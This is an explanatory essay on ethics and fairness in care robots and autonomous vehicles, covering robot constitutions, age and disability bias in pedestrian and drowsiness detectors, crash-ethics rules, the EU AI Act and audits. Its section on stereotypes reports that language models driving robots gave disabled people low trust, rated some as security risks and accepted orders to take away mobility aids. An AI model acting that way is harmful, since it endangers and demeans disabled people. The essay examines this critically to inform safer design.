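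The robot can usually avoid both a lie and a painful correction. It can ask the man what he did at the office, and he may talk about it until he no longer wants to leave. It can ask the widow about her husband. These questions are still a distraction, but they don't give either person a false belief.

If the widow keeps asking directly whether her husband is coming home, the robot may have to tell her that he has died or fetch somebody who can comfort her. The best justification for a kind lie would be that she had said in advance she would prefer one. A robot should never lie about its own actions, such as whether it has locked the door, called somebody or started recording, because people need that information to challenge what it is doing.

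A robot can also deceive people without saying anything. Andriella and colleagues mention an older person in a care home who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal. The comfort may be harmless, but if the person believes the seal is fond of them, it would be cruel for the home to take it away when the contract ends.

### What robot constitutions test

Developers can now write rules like these in ordinary language and put them in the prompt of the AI model controlling a robot. A list of such rules is called a robot constitution. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had AI models write such rules from hospital injury reports and images of risky situations, then tested the rules on a benchmark called ASIMOV.

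Most of the questions describe a situation and ask whether an instruction is undesirable. In one, a recycling robot receives an order to ignore a curious child and keep crushing rubbish. In another, a 68-year-old woman wants to reach a high shelf by standing on the edge of a chair. In a third, a man slices carrots without the guard on his slicer. The first situation endangers a bystander, while the other two endanger only the person acting.

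The model matched human judgements 84.3 percent of the time with the best constitution, more often than with the human-written constitutions or none. Automatic amendments raised one constitution's score from 68.7 to 80.6 percent. Long, detailed constitutions were also more robust when the underlying model was adversarial or compromised. Newer models would probably score higher than those available in early 2025, when the paper appeared.

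These scores measure whether a model recognises danger, which a robot needs to do before it can respond well. But under Slavkovik and colleagues' scheme, the woman may stand on her own chair if she insists, while the recycling robot may not crush rubbish next to the child, no matter who orders it to. A model that answers "undesirable" to both gets full marks without having to distinguish them or choose between warning the woman, fetching her a stepladder and refusing to bring the chair.

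The correct answers come from human votes, because people disagree about what is desirable. Voting is reasonable when the question is about a knife pointed at somebody, but it could build the majority's caution into a robot that works for a person who likes taking risks. Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend one constitution for everybody. They argue that written rules are useful partly because people can read and change them, so the wheelchair user could add a line about her ramp.

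A better benchmark for how robots respond to people whose judgement is in doubt would repeat the same instruction and change only the person giving it. For example, the robot could be asked to unlock the door at two in the morning by a man who is drunk, then by a man who thinks he is late for work, then by a man with dementia who wants to see a meteor shower and has already put on his coat. The test should penalise the robot equally for letting the man who thinks he is late for work walk off alone and for keeping the man with dementia inside.

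## Avoiding discrimination by age, disability or appearance

Suppose the man at the door is 85. If the robot questions him only because of his age, it may well be wrong about him, even if its figures on 85-year-olds are accurate. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of the average behaviour of a group they belong to.

### Three uses of a group trait

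A car uses age to give children more room when it slows down near a school, and to restrict an 85-year-old when it won't start for him. It uses age to rank people's lives when it can't avoid hitting one of two pedestrians and steers towards the older one.

An objection to one way a car uses people's ages need not apply to the others. Slowing down near a child delays the passenger by a few seconds and doesn't harm the child, so it hardly matters if the "child" turns out to be a short adult. A car that refuses to start for an 85-year-old may keep him from shops, friends and hospital appointments, even if he is one of the many people his age who drive well. The objection is that he suffers for other people's driving, and better statistics would help a bit, because the car could then restrict fewer safe drivers. Better statistics wouldn't help with ranking lives, because if steering towards the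 older pedestrian is wrong, it is wrong even when the car has both ages exactly right.

Using a person's age, disability or appearance is usually easiest to defend when it means giving them more room or time. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), for example, is about using thermal cameras at traffic lights to detect people who have trouble moving. Such a system could give them longer to cross.

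Giving some people extra room can still do harm. A delivery robot that keeps three metres from wheelchair users and one metre from everyone else treats wheelchair users as a hazard. A car that moves away from a child on its left may move closer to a cyclist on its right, which starts to look like ranking the child's safety above the cyclist's. Slowing down avoids that problem, so a car should generally slow down before it moves sideways.

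### The German rule on unavoidable crashes

Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, chaired by a former constitutional judge. Rule 9 of its 2017 report forbids software to distinguish between the possible victims of an unavoidable crash by "personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

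The rule applies only once a crash has become unavoidable, so a car may still slow down near children beforehand. The commission recommends similar caution in rule 5, which says that cars should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. These rules were only recommendations, but in 2021 Germany's parliament added a ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics to the country's road traffic law.

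A serious argument for ranking people by age is that a 10-year-old who dies may lose 70 years of life and an 80-year-old perhaps nine. Health services also count years of life when they decide which drugs to buy. In the Moral Machine experiment, which collected about 40 million online decisions about imaginary crashes, people tended to spare the young.

But a car choosing whom to hit is different from a health service choosing whom to help. Majority opinion is also a poor guide to how a minority should be treated. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022), a brief for an American disability-rights organisation, calls for particular care when majority opinion decides what counts as fair conduct in a crash. If most of the people surveyed are not disabled, they could easily conclude that disabled people's lives matter less.

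Practical reasons also support the rule. The commission points out in rule 8 that a real dilemma depends on the specific situation, including how unpredictably the people in it behave. To choose by age, a car with half a second left would have to estimate two strangers' ages and predict which of them would survive, when it should use that time to brake.

### A child and an adult at the kerb

Age is much more useful before a crash, when a car has to predict whether somebody will step into the road. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of children and 2 percent of adults at a certain kerb will step out without looking. These base rates are the starting probabilities, or priors. The car then detects a cue, such as running towards the kerb, that is 20 times as likely in people who will step out as in people who won't.

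The cue multiplies the odds by 20. For a child, odds of 1 to 9 become 20 to 9, and for an adult, odds of 2 to 98 become 40 to 98.

| Evidence | Chance that a child steps out | Chance that an adult steps out |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 10% | 2% |
| One cue | 69% | 29% |
| Two independent cues | 98% | 89% |

Age matters most after one cue (the middle row), when the gap between child and adult is 40 percentage points. The gap is 8 points before any cue and 9 after two.

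This is a good argument for using age when there is time for only one cue. Suppose the car brakes hard when the probability that a pedestrian will step out is above 50 percent, and one pedestrian in ten is a child. A car that ignored age would start with an estimate of 2.8 percent for every pedestrian and raise it to 37 percent after the cue, so it wouldn't brake hard for a child, even though a child who shows the cue is more likely than not to step out.

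The same numbers also support an argument against using age. After one cue, the car brakes hard for a child but not for an adult who does the same thing. Suppose 60 percent of people who are about to step out show the cue, and 3 percent of everyone else do. A car that brakes for anyone who shows the cue will miss 40 percent of the people who step out, whatever their age. If the car also uses age, it still misses 40 percent of the children who step out, and it misses every adult who steps out after showing only one cue.

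Ignoring age also has a drawback, because only 29 percent of the alarms about adults would be right, compared with 69 percent of those about children. No rule avoids such drawbacks completely, because when one group steps out more often than another, an imperfect detector can't have equal miss rates, equal false alarm rates and equally reliable alarms for both.

The conflict mostly disappears for mild responses. Under the threshold rule, slowing down was worthwhile at a probability of about 0.1 percent, and the probability for even the adult who has shown no cue is far above that. A car can slow for both the adult and the child, and slow more for the child. Age changes whether the car responds at all only when the threshold lies between their two probabilities.

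An older driver is a different case because the car can observe his driving for months. Suppose 10 percent of drivers over 85 are unsafe, compared with 2 percent of younger drivers. If a safe driver is 20 times more likely than an unsafe one to drive well for a month, then a month of good driving lowers the probability that the older driver is unsafe from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. That is below the 2 percent for a younger driver the car has not observed. A car that refused to start because of his age would be ignoring its best evidence about whether he is safe.

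### Detectors that miss children

A car can't give a child more room if it hasn't detected the child. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images in which two people had labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult. In the latest version of the study, the detectors missed 43.89 percent of the children and 23.75 percent of the adults on average. They did significantly worse on children in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

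A good overall score can hide a much higher miss rate for children. Faster RCNN, one of the most accurate detectors in the study, missed 5 percent of adults and 26 percent of children. PRNet, the least accurate, missed 45 percent of adults and 61 percent of children. Faster RCNN is clearly the better choice for both groups, but it misses children at five times the rate of adults. Since 97 percent of the pedestrians with age labels were adults, its overall score would hardly change if it missed twice as many children.

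At night the detectors missed 63 percent of children and 38 percent of adults. The exact figures are uncertain because the main night-time dataset contained only 68 labelled children, and all four datasets together contained 591. Differences by gender and skin tone were small on average, but at night the detectors missed women about 3 percentage points more often than men.

Li and colleagues suggest that detectors are worse at detecting children partly because smaller bodies give them less information. If so, they may also be worse at detecting very short adults and people sitting in wheelchairs.

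These percentages don't apply directly to a robotaxi, because they come from research detectors that process single images, while a robotaxi combines many images with laser and radar readings. But a child who is hard to detect in one image is usually hard to detect in the next. A detector that missed 26 percent of children in each image would therefore miss the same child five times in a row more often than the roughly 1 in 800 expected if its errors were independent.

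The evidence that pedestrian detectors perform worse on children is much stronger than the evidence for how much worse. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found clearly worse performance on children, and *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) cites newer studies that confirm it. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested how pose and concealment, rather than age, affect eight detectors, including three recent ones. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the upper body or head. A parked car that hides an adult's legs may hide nearly all of a small child.

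Developers often can't measure such gaps because datasets lack the necessary labels. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) observes that traditional datasets lack age labels and often fail to represent young pedestrians. *PMMA* (2026) reports that few datasets distinguish people who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes, and introduces one that does, with over 28,000 images and nine categories of pedestrian.

### The wheelchair user who moves backwards

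More training data doesn't always help. *We Count*, by Jutta Treviranus, describes an informal 2015 test of models that guide automated vehicles through junctions. Treviranus gave them the case of a friend who pushes herself backwards in her wheelchair, and every model chose to drive on, which would have run her over. The developers replied that the models needed more data about people in wheelchairs. After training on plenty of it, the models made the same choice with greater confidence, because they had learned that people in wheelchairs move forwards.

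Treviranus's account is an anecdote, with no model names or numbers, about software that is now more than ten years old. Moura retells it and adds that the system failed to recognise the friend as a person, which Treviranus doesn't mention. A designer needs to know which failure occurred, because a car that didn't detect her needs better sensors or training, while one that detected her but predicted she would roll away needs to check its predictions.

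Model confidence would help with the second problem. Suppose the car's model gives a wheelchair user a 1 percent chance of moving backwards at each observation, and an uninformed model gives 50 percent. A single backward push is then 50 times as likely under the uninformed model, so the car soon widens its predictions and leaves more room.

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) found that every model tested recognised powered wheelchairs less reliably than manual ones. The paper also warns that a classifier limited to a fixed list of categories can, with high confidence, misclassify a mobility aid that isn't on the list.

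People make this kind of mistake too. *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (Treviranus, 2017) describes Adam, who has cerebral palsy and also travels backwards in his wheelchair. He moves faster than most pedestrians, looks over his shoulder and doesn't keep to a straight line. At junctions, well-meaning strangers sometimes doubt that he is competent or sober, grab his wheelchair and push him back onto the pavement. They assume that he needs help because he is disabled, which is the same assumption Ghosh and colleagues accuse robot designers of making. Cerebral palsy also affects his speech, so he has difficulty explaining himself.

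Adam's case reveals a weakness in judging people by behaviour instead of identity. Suppose that facing away from the direction of travel is usually 20 times as common among people who are about to enter the road without looking as among everyone else. Adam always faces away, so the cue is useless in his case, and the car's estimate that he will enter without looking should stay at 2 percent. A car that applies the general figure will raise it to 29 percent. Slowing down for him as a result does no harm, but reporting him to the police could do a lot.

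### Drivers with unfamiliar faces

Driver monitoring systems can fail in the same way. *Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms* (2019) tested models on a set of faces with more dark-skinned people than the public datasets used to train them. Models trained on two of those datasets scored 50 percent, no better than guessing. Models trained on a third appeared to do well but failed systematically on certain groups, which an overall score would hide.

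Developers can correct some of this bias. *Bias Remediation in Driver Drowsiness Detection systems using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes a method that corrects for groups missing from the training data. The method improved detection for every group, so making a system fairer to one group needn't make it worse for another.

Both studies are old, and cameras and software have improved since. But *Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* (2021), a review, suggests that researchers were neglecting even common differences between drivers. Several studies had found lower accuracy for people who wear glasses, yet only 47 percent of the studies that monitored drivers' behaviour reported including anyone who wore them. The evidence on age conflicted, as one model worked better for older drivers and another worked worse.

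A disability can also look like drowsiness. Some people have a permanently drooping eyelid, and a system that measures how much of the pupil the lid covers may warn them on every journey. Comparing each driver with their own normal appearance would be better, but a driver who is exhausted when the car learns what is normal could get too few warnings afterwards.

### Robots that act on stereotypes

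A language model can lead a robot to rely on a stereotype when it has no evidence. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) gave two models a robot's task and a short description of a person, then compared the probabilities they assigned to the possible responses. When asked how far a factory robot should trust a co-worker, GPT-3.5 chose low trust for blind, paralysed and "mute" people. It didn't do so for "nonspeaking" people, although "mute" and "nonspeaking" can describe the same person.

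GPT-3.5 also chose pity as the expression a robot should show a blind person. Of all the people described, it predicted that only an autistic person would want the robot to stay far away, so even giving someone extra room can come from a stereotype. The other model, Mistral 7B, rated deaf people and people with ADHD as high security risks.

Both models tended to give non-disabled people a low priority for rescue. This still ranks lives by a personal trait, even if it may look like a welcome correction. A rescue robot should instead set priorities by who is trapped, bleeding or unable to get out alone.

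GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B are long out of date, so these results are weak evidence of how often current robots would do the same. Azeem and colleagues put the trait in the prompt, but a developer can often leave it out. Even then, a model with a camera may detect a white cane. The obvious test is to run the same scene with and without the cane and check whether any change in the robot's behaviour is justified.

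Azeem and colleagues also found that models accepted instructions to take away people's mobility aids. A relative worried about someone wandering off might well give a home robot that instruction, and it would sound like a safety measure.

### What the EU's AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act regulates two kinds of system that resemble impairment detectors, but its bans are narrower than they may sound. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the current text.

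An emotion recognition system infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data (data about their bodies and behaviour). The Act bans such systems only in workplaces and education, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. A delivery company therefore can't use cameras to check whether its drivers are cheerful, but it can use them to detect fatigue, which the Act's recitals don't treat as an emotion. A car that infers from a pedestrian's posture that she intends to cross may fit the definition, but the ban doesn't apply in the street.

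A biometric categorisation system uses biometric data to sort people into groups. The Act bans systems that do this to work out someone's race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Age and disability aren't on the list, so a machine may classify someone as a child or a wheelchair user.

Another ban explicitly covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A home robot that exploited its owner's dementia to sell him things he couldn't afford might well break this ban.

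Systems that the bans don't cover may still be high-risk. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it put emotion recognition and categorisation by sensitive traits on the high-risk list, which brings duties such as testing and human oversight. The amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed those duties, as IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* explains.

Cars are a special case because they have their own EU safety laws. Only a few of the AI Act's articles apply directly to high-risk AI in cars and certain other products, and on a literal reading the Act's bans aren't among them.

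### Equality law on age and disability

Equality law depends heavily on what the person was trying to do when the machine treated them badly.

| Law | Where it applies | Age | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2000/78 | Work and vocational training | Covered, but employers can justify some differences | Covered, with a duty to make reasonable accommodation |
| Equality Act 2010 (Great Britain) | Work, services and public functions, among others | Covered, but only for adults in services, and open to justification | Covered, with a duty to make reasonable adjustments |
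| Americans with Disabilities Act | Work, public bodies, transport and businesses open to the public | Not covered | Covered |
| US Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Work | Covered from the age of 40 | Not covered |
| US Age Discrimination Act of 1975 | Programmes with federal funding | Covered at any age, with exceptions | Not covered |

Suppose a robotaxi in London turns away a man with cerebral palsy because his slurred speech makes him seem drunk. Since his speech is an effect of his disability, the company would have to show that refusing him was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. It also has a defence if it didn't know he was disabled and couldn't reasonably have been expected to know, but it loses that defence once he explains his disability to a remote assistant.

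In the United States, a business may impose safety requirements on disabled customers, but the requirements must be based on actual risks, not speculation or stereotypes. Federal law would give much less protection to a passenger the robotaxi refused for being 90, because it doesn't generally ban private businesses from discriminating against customers by age. The EU directive doesn't cover customers either, although some member states' laws do. In Britain, the company would have to justify the refusal.

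None of these laws fits pedestrians very well, even though detecting some groups of pedestrians less reliably than others is the unequal error most likely to kill somebody. A woman crossing the road in a wheelchair isn't the robotaxi company's customer or employee, so if its detector misses her, her claim will probably depend on negligence or product safety law.

### A procedure for designers

Suppose a robotaxi company wants its software to flag passengers who seem too drunk to travel alone.

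An AI agent assessing passengers should start with what they do, such as whether they can answer a question or fasten a seat belt, and leave out their age and looks. Using a group trait such as age is easier to justify when the agent only uses it to give people more room and has no time to learn more about them, as when a vehicle approaches a child at the kerb.

The company should count false alarms and misses separately for each group. If one sober passenger in 200 has a speech impairment, and the software flags 30 percent of them but only 1 percent of other sober passengers, the overall false alarm rate is still only about 1.1 percent, so the problem would be easy to miss from that figure alone.

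The company then has to compare how the errors affect different riders. Over 100 rides a year, a rider without a speech impairment would get about one false alarm, while a rider with one would get about 30. A polite question after each alarm would be irritating, but a refused ride each time would make the service nearly useless to them. In that case, the company should either drop speech as a cue or stop refusing rides because of it.

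The aim should be to reduce errors in the group that has the most, not to close the gap in error rates by making the system worse for everybody else. A pedestrian detector could treat children and adults equally by missing more adults, which would help no one.

People also need a way to correct the software. A passenger could record once that their speech is always slurred, without naming a diagnosis, and a human assistant could overrule the software during the ride. Andriella and colleagues point out that settings people choose for themselves can be more transparent than ones a robot infers, but that relying on such settings puts people without the time, confidence or technical skill at a disadvantage. Treviranus adds that anyone who has to ask for special treatment gives up some privacy to get it. The service should therefore work acceptably for people who never change the settings.

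A refused passenger should be able to appeal to a person within a minute or two, and the company should use successful appeals to find faulty cues. A pedestrian can't appeal to a car that is two seconds away, so the company has to find errors that affect pedestrians before the car is on the road.

### What an audit costs

Auditing how a system treats a small group takes a lot of data. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a system misses 2 percent of one group and 1 percent of another, an auditor needs about 2,300 people from each. If one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, finding 2,300 wheelchair users means recording about 460,000 pedestrians. The wheelchair benchmark had only 47 test images of powered chairs. If a model got 90 percent of them right, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way.

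The auditor also needs to know who is disabled, information a fair system might otherwise avoid collecting. Moura argues that audits need better disability data but warns that disabled people already face too much surveillance and that gathering more data can expose them to discrimination.

The amended AI Act allows companies to use sensitive data, such as health information, to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, wouldn't be enough. They must also secure the sensitive data, restrict its reuse and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The EU's data protection bodies had asked for strict limits of this kind in January, according to the National Law Review. Age isn't a special category of data under EU law, so comparing children with adults to find bias is legally easier than comparing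 disabled people with others.

These safeguards hinder some good audits. The company isn't allowed to give other parties access to the data, but Moura wants outside experts and disabled people to do the checking. The permission also doesn't seem to cover high-risk systems in cars, because the article that grants it isn't among the few that apply to them directly. A carmaker would probably have to rely on general data protection law, for example by asking for explicit consent.

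Testing with paid volunteers would solve much of this problem. A company could invite people with many kinds of disability to a test track, ask for their consent, and let outside auditors watch how the car responds. Volunteers may move more carefully than they would on a real street, but the company wouldn't have to guess strangers' diagnoses from street video.

Even a careful audit by group can overlook somebody like Adam. Treviranus argues that disabled people have in common only their distance from the average in the data, not a trait that would put them in one group. A car could avoid most wheelchair users and still hit the one who moves backwards. Auditors should therefore also sort their recordings by how unusual the movement is, regardless of who is moving, and check whether errors are more common for the most unusual movements. This requires no medical information, and it could also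 reveal problems with people whose impairment isn't visible on camera, such as a pedestrian with dementia.
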